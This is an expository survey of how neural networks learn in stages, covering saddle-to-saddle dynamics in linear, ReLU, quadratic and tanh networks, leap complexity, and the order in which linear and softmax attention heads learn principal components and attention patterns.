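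Karkada and colleagues found the same shapes for months and years in Gemma 2 2B, a transformer with about two billion parameters. For the American states, Gemma's leading directions vary slowly across the map, as they do in the word embeddings. The match is imperfect in places. For example, the other meaning of "may" pushes the month out of position in the word embeddings, but Gemma can use context to distinguish the two meanings.

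These results describe only the final geometry, because Karkada and colleagues obtained their word embeddings by decomposing M* directly and studied Gemma only after training. For word2vec starting from small weights, the geometry and the learning-time formula together imply that the yearly wave should appear before the half-yearly one. No such formula exists for Gemma. A transformer could reach the same circle by learning the waves in another order or all at once, and only measurements during training can distinguish these possibilities.

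## Two-layer nonlinear networks: where the covariance stops setting the order

The word embedding models differ from the solvable case in their loss and data, but they are still linear. Most networks apply a nonlinear function at each hidden unit, so the two covariance matrices no longer determine the whole course of training. Zhang and colleagues explain why both linear and nonlinear networks learn in stages, pausing at solutions that need few units. The covariance between inputs and outputs predicts the order in which a network reaches those solutions only for some types of unit.

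### Narrow solutions inside wide networks

The account applies to any layer that adds up the contributions of its units. Each unit has input weights u, which determine what it computes, and output weights v, which multiply the result. Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has finished training, so its gradient is zero. A network with two hidden neurons computes the same function if both have input weights u and they split the output weights v, for example into 0.3v and 0.7v. Its gradient is also zero, because each component equals the corresponding component in the one-neuron network or a fixed multiple of it. The same holds if the second neuron instead has all its weights set to zero, provided that a neuron with zero input weights outputs zero.

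Zhang and colleagues prove that every point of zero gradient in a narrow network, including the best solution the network can reach, reappears in this way in every wider network of the same type. If the wider network can fit the data better, such a point is a saddle in linear networks and, under mild conditions, in other networks.

Some activation functions allow further versions of the same solution. ReLU doubles its output when its input doubles, so the second neuron's input weights can be any positive multiple of u. In a linear network, they can be any linear combination of the other neurons' input weights. Networks that start from small weights approach saddles whose weights are zero, proportional or linearly dependent in this way.

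The second part of the account concerns invariant manifolds, sets of weights that training cannot leave. If two neurons have the same weights, they also have the same gradient, so they stay identical. A neuron whose weights are all zero keeps them at zero, provided its output is zero when its input weights are zero. Two ReLU neurons with proportional weights keep them proportional, and linear neurons keep any linear dependence among their weights. Each of these relations lowers the effective width by one.

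Together, the two results describe a possible route through training. Near a saddle of effective width one, a small change that breaks exactly one relation moves the network onto a manifold of effective width two. Training then stays on this manifold until it reaches a point of zero gradient, which is another saddle if two units cannot fit the data. But random starting weights never satisfy the relations exactly, so the theory must also explain why training should stay close to such a route.

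### What "simple" means in each network

Because simplicity here means a small effective width, it takes a different form in each type of network.

| Network | What increases from stage to stage |
|---|---|
| linear | the rank of the function |
| ReLU | the number of kinks, where the slope changes |
| convolutional | the number of different kernels |
| quadratic (each neuron squares its input) | the number of neurons with large weights |

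A function can be simple for one network and not for another. Zhang and colleagues trained a convolutional network without an activation function on inputs of four numbers, with the target (x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + x₄)/√5. An ordinary linear network needs only one neuron to represent this target. The convolutional network applies each kernel to the first pair of numbers and then to the second, and the target requires the pattern (1, 1) on the first pair and (−1, 1) on the second. Since these patterns are not proportional, the network needs two kernels, and during training it paused at a solution that uses only one.

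The ReLU example has two training points, input (1, 0.5) with output 1 and input (−1, 2) with output −1. The output equals the first coordinate, so a linear network can learn both points in one stage. A single ReLU neuron cannot fit both, because all its outputs have the same sign. The 50-neuron ReLU network first reached a plateau that one neuron could represent, and then a solution that requires two.

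### Separation by the data

In linear networks, training stays near the route because the modes differ in strength. Every neuron's weights turn towards the strongest mode, so the weight matrix becomes approximately rank one. Zhang and colleagues call this a timescale separation between directions. Their proof requires units that are linear in their weights, but these units may receive any fixed function z(x) of the inputs. The covariance of the outputs with z then replaces Σyx.

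ReLU networks probably separate directions in a similar way. Earlier studies found that the fastest-growing direction is the one in which a ReLU neuron's output correlates most strongly with the target. In the example with two inputs, the fastest-growing direction for a neuron with a negative output weight is (−1, 2), where the average product of neuron output and target has size 1.12. For a positive output weight, it is (1, 0.5), with size 0.56. The network should therefore learn the second example first. Ordinary covariance doesn't give this order, because it has only one mode when there is a single output.

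On real images, the linear prediction still roughly matches the plateaus of ReLU networks. Zhang and colleagues trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. Both kinds of network plateaued twice, and the second plateau was longer for digits that are harder to tell apart. The singular value that governs the second plateau in the linear network is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1, but 1.38 for 3 and 5. These tasks have a substantial linear part, so the results do not show what happens when the covariance is zero.

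### Separation by the starting weights

Quadratic units separate for a different reason. If the input and output weights of such a unit have the same size v, its early growth follows, in suitable units of time,

v̇ = v², with the solution v(t) = 1 / (1/v₀ − t),

where v̇ is the rate of change of v and v₀ is its starting value. Suppose one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009. The first reaches 1 at t = 100 − 1 = 99. At that time the second is at 1/(111.1 − 99), or about 0.08. Under exponential growth at a common rate, the second would be at 0.9, because the ratio between the two would never change. With quadratic growth, a unit that is slightly ahead also grows faster in percentage terms, so a small initial lead becomes a large one.

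This separates the units even when the data do not favour any direction. Zhang and colleagues trained ten quadratic neurons on the target x₁² + x₂², with independent, normally distributed inputs. Rotating the inputs changes nothing in this task, yet the network paused with one large neuron before a second grew. The random starting weights determined which neuron grew first and which direction it represented.

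The data still affect the timing. If a unit grows as v̇ = s·v², where s measures how strongly the data drive it, it reaches order one at about time 1/(s·v₀). A unit with s = 0.95 and v₀ = 0.010 therefore finishes before one with s = 1 and v₀ = 0.009. In a linear network, the starting value enters only through a logarithm, so this small a difference would hardly matter. Predicting the order in a quadratic network can therefore require knowing the starting weights as well as the data.

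The two mechanisms also produce different weights. When the data separate directions, all the neurons share a learned direction. When the starting weights separate units, a few neurons compute the learned function and the weights of the others stay near zero, which makes the network easier to prune.

For other activation functions, Zhang and colleagues base their prediction on the lowest power in the function's expansion around zero. If it is the first power, they expect the data to separate directions. If it is the second, they expect the starting weights to separate units. They conjecture that higher powers separate units even more strongly. With v̇ = v³, the second unit in the example above would be at only 0.02 when the first reached 1. This rule applies only if the data have a nonzero average for the lowest-power term.

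### Why tanh networks are an exception

Tanh is almost linear near zero, so a tanh network with small weights learns almost like a linear one and develops weights of rank one. In a linear network, rank-one weights mean that a single neuron could replace all the others. For tanh this is only true while the weights are small. Doubling a neuron's input from 0.1 to 0.2 very nearly doubles its output, from 0.0997 to 0.197, but doubling the input from 1 to 2 raises the output only from 0.76 to 0.96. Once the weights have grown, two tanh neurons whose input weights are proportional but differ in size no longer have nearly proportional outputs, so no single neuron can replace them.

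For this reason, rank-one weights do not keep a tanh network on a manifold of effective width one. The network can start using the differences between its neurons before it gets close to the one-neuron saddle. In a simulation with a target made of two tanh neurons, the network developed rank-one weights before its first abrupt drop in loss, as expected, but the theory could not predict what followed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not go from saddle to saddle in general.

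The covariance still determines when such a network first makes progress. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) studies networks with one output and a smooth activation function such as tanh. Let Γ be the length of the vector of covariances between the inputs and the output, and let ε be the starting size of the weights. The time to leave the saddle at zero is proportional to ln(1/ε)/Γ with two small weight matrices and to 1/(εΓ) with three.

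Rawal and DeWeese also show that a network can learn several parts of a target together as it leaves this saddle. For the target tanh(x₁) + 2·tanh(x₂), with independent standard normal inputs, the network initially grows along the direction (1, 2), learning both parts in a fixed ratio of 1 to 2 instead of learning the larger one first. A linear network with a separate output for each part would learn them one after the other. The result requires Γ > 0.

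### What is proved and what is conjectured

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Narrow solutions reappear as points of zero gradient in wider networks | proved, at any depth |
| Equal, zero, proportional or dependent units stay that way, where the activation allows it | proved, at any depth |
| Small linear units separate by direction | proved for the approximate equations of early training |
| Small quadratic units separate from one another | derived for the approximate equations of early training |
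| Later stages repeat the first | heuristic in general, supported by simulations |
| ReLU units separate by direction; higher powers separate units | conjectured |
| The same rules hold within each layer of a deep network | conjectured |

Zhang and colleagues note that a proof covering all of training without special assumptions about the inputs or the initial alignment of the weights existed only for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) contains a theorem for networks with full weight matrices, in which the modes become active at the same relative times as in Gidel and colleagues' proof.

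Even in linear networks, the effective width alone does not identify the saddle. With ten modes, for example, each of the 45 possible pairs gives a saddle of effective width two. When the inputs are whitened, training approaches the saddle with the two strongest modes, but Zhang and colleagues describe the general problem of finding the next saddle as open.

For deep ReLU networks, there is a proof only for the first step. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies the directions in which all the weights can grow away from zero together. It proves that, in the fastest of these directions, later layers are closer to rank one. In layer ℓ, counted from the input, the first singular value is larger than the second by a factor of at least about ℓ^(1/4), up to a constant that depends on the data. ReLU also has less and less effect in later layers.

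Early layers can have a rank higher than one. Bantzis and colleagues placed eight inputs evenly around a circle, with targets alternating between 1 and −1, and used a network with three weight matrices. The fastest escape with rank-one weights has speed 0.414, but a first layer of rank two allows a speed of 0.5. In simulations, the faster escape occurred more often in wider networks. The covariance between inputs and targets is zero, so a linear network would learn nothing. ReLU neurons can still learn because their outputs correlate with the targets.

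Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on handwritten digits. After the first saddle, every layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly layers four to six, and a second appeared towards the end of training. They conjecture that later saddles increase the "bottleneck rank", the smallest number of intermediate values through which the whole function could pass. The claim that wide networks reliably find the fastest escape is also a conjecture. None of these results gives an order in which the network learns the patterns in its data.

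### A target with zero covariance

The simplest target that the covariance misses is the product of two inputs, y = x₁x₂, where each input is 1 or −1 with equal probability.

| x₁ | x₂ | y | x₁y | x₂y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The last two columns average to zero, so y has zero covariance with each input, even though the two inputs together determine it completely. Every mode strength is zero, and the best linear fit always outputs zero. More examples do not help, because any covariance in a random sample is due to chance and shrinks as the sample grows, typically from about 0.1 with 100 examples to about 0.01 with 10,000.

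A quadratic network can learn this target, because a different average is not zero. The average of y times the matrix xxᵀ is [0 1; 1 0], which has eigenvalue 1 along (1, 1) and −1 along (1, −1). These directions correspond to the two neurons in the identity

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

With only the first neuron, the network outputs 1 when the inputs agree and 0 when they differ, so the average squared error falls from 1 to 0.5. The second neuron removes the remaining error. The two eigenvalues have the same size, so the data do not determine which neuron comes first. Starting from small random weights, some runs should learn to recognise agreement first and others disagreement. For the product of three inputs, the corresponding matrix is also zero.

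### Leap complexity

A product of many inputs is easier to learn if the target also contains products of fewer of those inputs. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this with a number they call the leap. For ±1 inputs, the target can be written as a sum of products, added one at a time. Each new product may contain inputs that have not appeared before. The leap is the largest number of new inputs in any one step, when the products are ordered to make that number as small as possible.

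The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1 because each term adds one new input, while x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3 because its only term adds all three at once.

The difference comes from the slopes at the start of training. Suppose there are d inputs, most of them irrelevant, and a neuron's input weights all start at about 1/√d. The neuron's response to the product x₁x₂x₃ is roughly proportional to w₁w₂w₃, so the slope for w₁ is proportional to w₂w₃, or about 1/d, and the slopes for w₂ and w₃ are about the same size. With 100 inputs, each slope is about 0.01, and the network has to find all three relevant inputs from slopes this small.

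In the longer target, the term x₁ gives w₁ a slope of order one, so the network learns the first input quickly. The term x₁x₂ then gives w₂ a slope proportional to w₁, which is now large. Once w₂ has grown, the last term does the same for w₃. The target's covariance is 1 with x₁ and zero with x₂ and x₃, both at the start and after the network has learned the first term. The covariance therefore predicts the first step but not the other two.

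Abbe and colleagues conjecture that, with a fresh example at each step, learning a target with leap L takes about d^(L−1) training steps if L is at least 2, and about d steps if L is 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of irrelevant inputs would roughly double the training time for x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and quadruple it for x₁x₂x₃. Adding terms to a target can make it much faster to learn. The product of four inputs should take about d³ steps on its own, but only about d steps if the target also contains the product of the first two. Kernel methods, which keep their features fixed, need at least about d⁴ examples in both cases.

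In one experiment, Abbe and colleagues used 100 inputs and a target with four terms: the first input, and the products of the first 5, first 9 and first 14 inputs. The network learned the terms in this order, with plateaus between them. All four terms have the same size and apply to every example, so neither frequency nor output size can explain the order. With 50 inputs and the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, a two-layer network found the relevant inputs in fewer than 5,000 steps without stopping at any saddle. A network can therefore learn in a definite order without visible plateaus.

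The leap depends on which terms are present, not on their sizes. In the target x₁ + 10x₂x₃, the product accounts for 99% of the variance, but its initial signal is smaller by a factor of about √d. With d = 10,000 inputs, that factor is 100, which outweighs the tenfold difference in size, so the network should find x₁ first. With 25 inputs, the product may well come first. As in Qiu and colleagues' experiments on unequal parity tasks, size and difficulty both matter at the start, but difficulty matters more as the number of inputs grows.

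The proof covers only part of the conjecture. It assumes normally distributed inputs, a two-layer network trained one layer at a time, an extra operation that limits the weights, and targets in which each term contains the previous one. The conjecture excludes rare combinations of coefficients. It also assumes that training never reuses an example, and Abbe and colleagues expect that reusing examples would reduce the number needed.

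The benefit of extra data also depends on the architecture. In *Sometimes less is more*, ordinary multilayer networks learned parities better with more distinct examples, but more examples sometimes made transformers less accurate when the number of training steps was fixed. The transformers' accuracy on the training data was low too, which indicates slower learning rather than a failure to generalise. Scaling the number of steps with the amount of data reduced the effect but did not remove it.

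### Covariance with other features

One could argue that covariance still sets the learning order if it is measured between the target and suitable features instead of the raw inputs. For example, if a network receives the product x₁x₂ as an additional input, this feature has a covariance of 1 with the target, and even a linear network can learn it as an ordinary mode.

This reply needs a rule for choosing the features, because the target is itself a function of the inputs, and someone who already knows it can always pick a feature that covaries with it perfectly. Measuring covariance with every possible feature isn't enough either. In the target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, both terms have a covariance of 1 with the output, yet a network with many irrelevant inputs should learn x₁ first. With 100 inputs there are 161,700 products of three, so the prediction also has to include how easily the network can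 build each feature.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) takes the features from the network's own neurons. It divides the neurons of a two-layer network into active ones, which already contribute to the output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still small. A dormant neuron's utility is the average product of its output and the remaining error. Each dormant neuron turns towards higher utility until one of them becomes active. The active neurons then adjust to reduce the loss, and the process repeats with the new error.

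In linear networks, this procedure gives the familiar modes. Kunin and colleagues found that quadratic networks trained on modular addition learn waves as features, in decreasing order of the size of their coefficients. This supports the reply, since strength again sets the order once the data are expressed in waves. However, the procedure has to recalculate the utilities after every stage, and the starting weights affect which neuron becomes active first. Kunin and colleagues' proof that the procedure matches gradient flow covers only diagonal linear networks with vanishing starting weights.

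*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks. At each layer, its procedure averages y·zzᵀ over the data, where z is the vector of current features, and keeps the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. A random nonlinear layer turns these directions into the features for the next step. For y = x₁x₂, the first layer's average contains the matrix [0 1; 1 0] found above, so the procedure picks out the two relevant inputs. In telling animals from vehicles in small photographs, it did as well as or better than networks early in training, especially with little data.

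The procedure is based on training one layer at a time, with much smaller starting weights in later layers. It can predict each layer only after the previous layer's features are known, so the whole sequence cannot be read from a single matrix before training, unlike in a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs. The procedure also depends on each step leaving a detectable signal for the next. When the target is only the product x₁x₂x₃, its covariance with the inputs and the first matrix of Dandi and colleagues are both zero, so any direction the first layer selects comes from chance variation in the sample.

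## Linear attention on in-context regression: one head at a time

Covariance can predict the learning order of a nonlinear network only if it is measured with suitable features. In a simplified form of attention, the architecture supplies those features. Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a text, and it consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. The dot product of one position's query with a second position's key is a score that determines how much of the second position's value the head passes to the first. Normally, a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The layer adds up the outputs of its heads.

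In-context learning is a transformer's ability to learn a new task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) worked out how this ability develops in a single attention layer without the softmax.

### Inferring a rule from the prompt

Each prompt contains N examples of an input vector x and a number y, followed by a test input z. Within a prompt, every y equals w·x for the same hidden vector w, and the model has to output w·z. For example, if w is (3, 1), then x = (1, 0) has y = 3, x = (0, 1) has y = 1, and the correct output for z = (1, 2) is 5. Each prompt has a new, randomly drawn w, so memorising one does not help.

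A linear network that received the raw prompt would learn nothing. Both w and the inputs are as likely to point in one direction as in the opposite one, so the correct answer has zero covariance with every number in the prompt. It does covary with products of those numbers. Linear attention uses the scores themselves as weights, divided by N. In the simplest kind of head, example n has the value v·yₙ and the key k·xₙ, and the test input has the query q·z, where the number v and the vectors k and q are trainable. Summed over the examples, the head contributes

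v (β·k)(q·z), with β = (1/N) Σ yₙxₙ.

Despite its name, linear attention is therefore a nonlinear function of the prompt. The vector β is the input-output covariance of the examples inside one prompt. In a long prompt it is close to Λw, where Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, so the correct answer is close to β·(Λ⁻¹z). The model must get w from the prompt, but Λ is the same in every prompt, and training can store its inverse in the weights. (The layer has some other weights, which Zhang, Singh and colleagues set to zero at the start. They proved that training on this task leaves them there.)

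### Merged keys and queries

Many theoretical papers merge the key and query weights of each head into one matrix U, so that the head contributes v·βᵀUz. This model is exactly a two-layer linear network in which each head acts as a hidden neuron. If x has D entries, the network's inputs are the D² products of an entry of β with an entry of z. The network has a single output, so it has only one mode, and its learning can have only one stage. A single merged head could express the whole solution.

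In simulations with eight heads and D = 4, the loss stayed on a plateau and then dropped once. The plateau lasts about ln(1/ε)/s, where ε is the initial size of the weights and s is the Euclidean norm of the vector of covariances between the answer and the D² products. If Λ has eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, then s is about 0.19, and ε = 0.01 gives a plateau of about 24 time units.

Theorists still use the merged form. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) merges the keys and queries and also fixes the value matrix, which leaves one trainable matrix. The output is then linear in the weights, as in a network without a hidden layer, so training encounters no saddles.

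### Separate keys and queries

Transformers in practical use keep the key and query weights separate. While all the weights are small, a head of the simplest kind follows

dv/dt = kᵀΛ²q, dk/dt = vΛ²q, dq/dt = vΛ²k.

The matrix Λ² is the average of the correct answer times βzᵀ. It contains the same D² covariances as the merged model, arranged in a square instead of a list. The arrangement matters because a list has only one singular value, while a D × D matrix can have D. The modes of Λ² are the eigenvectors of Λ, the principal components of the inputs. A component with input variance λ has mode strength λ².

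Both k and q turn towards the strongest component because they grow fastest along it. By the time a head's weights along the component with λ = 0.4 have grown a hundredfold, those along the component with λ = 0.3 have grown only about 13-fold (100^(0.3²/0.4²) ≈ 13). The weights don't need to turn if training starts from a suitable initialization. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), linear attention starts from weights based on the identity matrix, and training only changes how strongly the model scales each of a fixed set of directions.

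Zhang, Singh and colleagues then assume that the growing head is exactly aligned with one component and that the other heads stand still. The lengths of k and q stay equal to the size of v if they start equal, and from small weights they are always nearly equal. One equation then describes the head:

dv/dt = λ²v² − λ³cv⁵, with c = 1 + (1 + T/λ)/N,

where T is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Growth stops at v³ = 1/(λc), which is close to 1/λ for long prompts, as the inverse of Λ requires. The product θ = v³ follows the same kind of equation as a mode in a linear network with three weight matrices,

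dθ/dt = 3θ^(4/3)(λ² − λ³cθ),

with λ² as the mode strength.

After m heads have grown, the model performs principal component regression with m components. It projects the test input onto the m directions in which inputs vary most and applies the hidden rule to the projection. Suppose the two principal components in the small example above are the coordinate axes, with more variance along the first. For w = (3, 1) and z = (1, 2), the model's answer in a long prompt is about 0 at the start, about 3 after the first head has grown, and about 5 after the second. Kunin and colleagues get the same sequence with their procedure of dormant and active units, which adds one principal component at each step.

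### Predicted losses and drop times

Each drop in the loss equals the eigenvalue λ of the component just learned for long prompts, and λ/c for shorter ones. The table gives the predictions for eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The times come from the early growth equation dv/dt = λ²v², which implies that a head reaches order one at a time of about 1/(λ²v₀). These times are for heads that start at v₀ = 0.01, each already aligned with its own component.

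| Components in use | Loss, 31 examples | Loss, very long prompts | Time of the drop to this loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 625 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.3 | 1,111 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0 | 10,000 |

Some loss remains with 31 examples even though four would determine w exactly. An exact solution requires the inverse of the covariance of each prompt's inputs, but the model can only apply one fixed matrix to all prompts. The merged model ends at the same solution and loss.

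Zhang, Singh and colleagues simulated this case with four heads and six random starts. The loss dropped abruptly four times, and the plateaus were close to the predicted values. At each drop, the key and query weights of one head grew and aligned with the next principal component. Numerical solutions of the one-head equation closely matched the growth of the value weights. The gradient is zero at 16 solutions, one for each subset of the four components, but training from small weights visited only the five in the table.

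The pattern also held when prompts varied in length. When the model had to predict every y from the examples before it, the loss plateaued at different values, which the theory again predicted once 1/N was replaced with its average. Simulations with 32 and 64 input dimensions gave noisier curves of a similar shape. Larger starting weights shortened all the plateaus, and at the largest scale the loss decayed exponentially, without stages.

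The timing is less predictable than the losses. In a two-layer linear network with θ0 = 0.001, halving every starting weight delays the halfway point of a mode of strength 1 by 20%. In linear attention, the same change doubles the length of the first plateau. A later plateau lasts about 1/(λ²v), where v is the size that the next head has reached when the plateau begins. That size depends on the head's random start and on its growth during the earlier stages. Zhang, Singh and colleagues say this is why the later drops varied more from run to run.

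### Heads with several keys and queries

A head in a practical transformer has many key and query directions. Suppose it has R pairs of vectors k and q, all sharing one value weight v. The first pair grows slowly because it has to grow together with v from near zero. The other pairs then grow much faster because v multiplies their gradients and is already large.

The one-head equation gives a rough estimate of the difference. After a head has learned the component with λ = 0.4 from long prompts, v is about 1.36. A further pair along the component with λ = 0.3 then grows exponentially at a rate of about 1.36 × 0.09 = 0.12, and takes about 38 time units to grow from 0.01 to 1. A new head starting at 0.01 would need about 1,111 time units.

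Long plateaus therefore occur only when the model needs a new head, which happens when the number of components learned so far is a multiple of R. Zhang, Singh and colleagues tested this with eight components. With R = 1, the loss had a plateau at every number of learned components from 0 to 7. With R = 2, it had clear plateaus at 0, 2, 4 and 6, and with R = 4 only at 0 and 4. In between, plateaus were brief or absent. The loss curve of a model with large heads can thus show far fewer stages than there are components, even if the model still learns the components in order.

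### More heads and equal eigenvalues

Heads can also grow at different times even when the components they learn have equal variance. Zhang, Singh and colleagues simulated training with eigenvalues 0.35, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.15. With one key-query pair per head, the loss could still pause between two components of equal variance, although some random starts skipped the pause. They attributed the pauses to differences in the heads' starting weights.

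Zhang and colleagues derived this effect in their later work on saddle-to-saddle dynamics. A head's contribution is quadratic in its key and query weights jointly, so heads separate by their starting weights through the same v̇ = v² mechanism as quadratic neurons. They used this to predict two differences between linear attention and a linear network, and tested both predictions on tasks with three modes of the same relative strengths.

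The first prediction concerns width. Extra hidden neurons make little difference to a linear network, but adding heads to linear attention shortened the plateaus. With the same distribution of starting weights, more heads leave smaller gaps between neighbouring starting values. Suppose two heads respond equally strongly to different components, with growth dv/dt = v². If they start at 0.020 and 0.015, they reach order one at times of about 50 and 67. With more heads, the two largest starting values might be 0.025 and 0.024, and those heads would reach order one at about 40 and 42, too close together for a clear plateau.

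The other test used modes of more equal strength. This shortened linear attention's plateaus too, but did not remove them. When the strengths are exactly equal, a linear network has only its first plateau, but linear attention with 25 heads still had plateaus between learning one mode and the next.

### What the covariance still determines

The covariance rule still ranks the directions here, using the covariance between the correct answer and the products of β with the test input. The singular values of this covariance are the squares of the input variances. Components with larger variance are therefore learned first, provided that the eigenvalues differ enough for the data to outweigh chance differences between the starting weights.

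Input variance alone gives the right learning order only because w has the same variance in every direction. If w has its own covariance matrix Σw, the same calculation gives ΛΣwΛ in place of Λ². For example, if two components have input variances 0.4 and 0.2, and w has variance 1 along the first and 9 along the second, the mode strengths are 0.16 and 0.36. The model should then learn the second component first, even though its input variance is smaller.

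The rule does not give the exact time of each drop, because that time also depends on the starting weights. The time is 1/λ², which the data determine, multiplied by a number that depends on the starting weights and differs from head to head. When several components have equal eigenvalues, their order and the pauses between them depend on the random start.

Even the ranking depends on the training method and the task. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that a simplified version of the Muon optimizer trains all the heads at the same time. The task also has to rule out memorising. When Zhang, Singh and colleagues gave a share of the prompts the same fixed w, the merged model partly memorised that w, and some of the weights that should be zero according to the theory no longer stayed at zero.

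Adding the softmax makes the equations intractable in general, so Zhang, Singh and colleagues tested softmax attention only by simulation. On the same data, the loss still dropped abruptly once with merged keys and queries and several times with separate ones, with much slower progress between drops.

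## Softmax transformers on controlled tasks

The softmax makes the equations for attention intractable in general, so researchers have restricted the weights or built tasks whose patterns they know in advance. Softmax transformers often learn these patterns one after another, but the order follows from a covariance in only some of the tasks.

### Rank grows in stages

Besides its key, query and value matrices, a head usually has an output matrix, which multiplies its values. In *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023) studied transformers in which all four matrices are diagonal. Each diagonal entry of the key-query product or the value-output product is then the product of two weights, as in the two-weight network.

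While its weights are small, each pair grows like a mode in a two-layer linear network, with the mode strength replaced by g, the steepness of the loss as a function of the pair's product. If all the weights start at size α, the pair with the largest g reaches order one first, at a time of about ln(1/α)/g. The active weights then settle near a saddle, where each remaining pair has a new g, and the process repeats. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that, as α shrinks to zero, at most one pair becomes active in each stage, so the rank of one product matrix in one head rises by at most one.

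The starting values of g are averages over the training data, so they can serve as mode strengths in the first stage, but they may not predict the later stages. For example, if three pairs start with g equal to 1, 0.5 and 0.4, the first becomes active at time 1, in units of ln(1/α). If the other two values of g stay the same, their pairs follow at times 2 and 2.5. If learning the first pair changes those values to 0.25 and 1.2, the third pair becomes active at time 1.5, ahead of the second. This reordering can't happen in a two-layer linear network with whitened inputs, because learning one mode leaves the others unchanged.

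The proof assumes diagonal matrices, tiny starting weights, gradient flow, smooth activation functions and training of the attention weights alone. It also assumes that no two pairs become active at the same moment and that the weights settle at finite values, which cross-entropy does not guarantee.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also used Adam to train vision transformers, which classify images, and GPT-2 without these restrictions. Random starting weights already have high rank, so they measured the stable rank of the change in the weights since the start of training. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. Four equal singular values give a stable rank of 4, while values of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.33. The stable rank of the change rose gradually and stayed low compared with that of the starting weights. This growth was easier to see on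 ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, where the rank of the change did not grow much. Smaller starting weights also made the growth easier to see.

These experiments support the claim that the networks learn in stages, but they give little evidence about the order. The stable rank counts directions without identifying them, so a network that learned its weakest pattern first would show the same rise.

### Copying from three groups of positions

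To find out which pattern a transformer learns first, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, built sequences in which they controlled how much each earlier position matters. Each token depends on the previous 12, split into three groups of four. To generate a token, they average the one-hot vectors in each group, multiply each average by the group's own matrix, add the three results and turn the sum into probabilities with a softmax. The matrices are random and orthogonal, so they preserve lengths, but they are then scaled so that each is m times as large as the next. A larger matrix gives its group more influence, and by default the four nearest positions have the most.

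A transformer with one layer and three heads learned the groups in order of importance. At the start, every head spread its attention evenly. At time 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. At time 300, one head had moved to the second group, while the other two still attended mainly to the first. By time 1,000, each head attended to a different group. Yüksel and colleagues describe this as a shift from competition to cooperation. The shift also occurred when they reversed the order of importance, so it does not require the nearest positions to matter most.

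The model learned how to use each group at the same time as it learned to attend to that group. Yüksel and colleagues trained comparison models that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. During training, the full model's predictions came close to those of the 4-token model, then the 8-token model and finally the 12-token model. If the full model had learned only where to attend, its predictions would not have come close to those of trained models with shorter contexts.

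Yüksel and colleagues removed layer normalization, which rescales the vector at each position, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. They also merged the key and query matrices. None of these changes, alone or together, altered the stages much. Unlike a merged head in linear attention, a single head cannot solve the whole task here, because it has only one attention pattern and one value matrix for three groups.

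The starting weights and the differences in importance between groups both affected how the model learned. When the attention weights started at exactly zero and the value matrices were identical, the heads stayed identical, as neurons with equal weights do, and the model learned only the first pattern. The loss curve had three clear stages with m = 1.5, but the stages overlapped with m = 1.3. When all three groups were equally important (m = 1), chance differences between the heads determined which pattern the model learned first, and it then learned the other two together.

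The amount of data limited how many stages the model completed. With 600 training sequences, it attended mostly to the two most important groups and hardly to the third, even after it had begun to fit noise. If training stops at the best validation loss, a model trained on little data therefore behaves like one with a shorter context.

### Importance as a rearranged covariance

Yüksel and colleagues analysed a simpler version of the task with squared loss, where each group is a single position. The inputs at different positions are independent and whitened, and the correct output is the sum of A_k·x_k over the positions, plus noise. The covariance between the output and the input at position k is then exactly A_k. Importance is the Frobenius norm of A_k (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), which can be computed from the training data before training.

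The order appears in the singular values of a table that rearranges the covariances, with one row per position listing all the entries of that position's A_k. Yüksel and colleagues assume that these rows are at right angles to one another, so the singular values are the importances. The ordinary mode strengths would not show the order. If the matrices are orthogonal ones scaled by 3, 2 and 1, every mode of the full Σyx has the same strength, √(9 + 4 + 1) ≈ 3.7, so a two-layer linear network would learn all three positions together. The table matches the architecture, because each head combines one value matrix with one pattern over positions. In linear attention too, the covariances had to be arranged to match what a single head can compute.

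For this version, Yüksel and colleagues proved parts of the observed sequence. If all h heads start out identical and already lean towards the most important position, they all end up attending to it, each with the value matrix A₁/h. One head could do the same, so the effective width is one. Heads that start almost identical also follow this path for a limited time, and they follow it for longer the more similar they are at the start.

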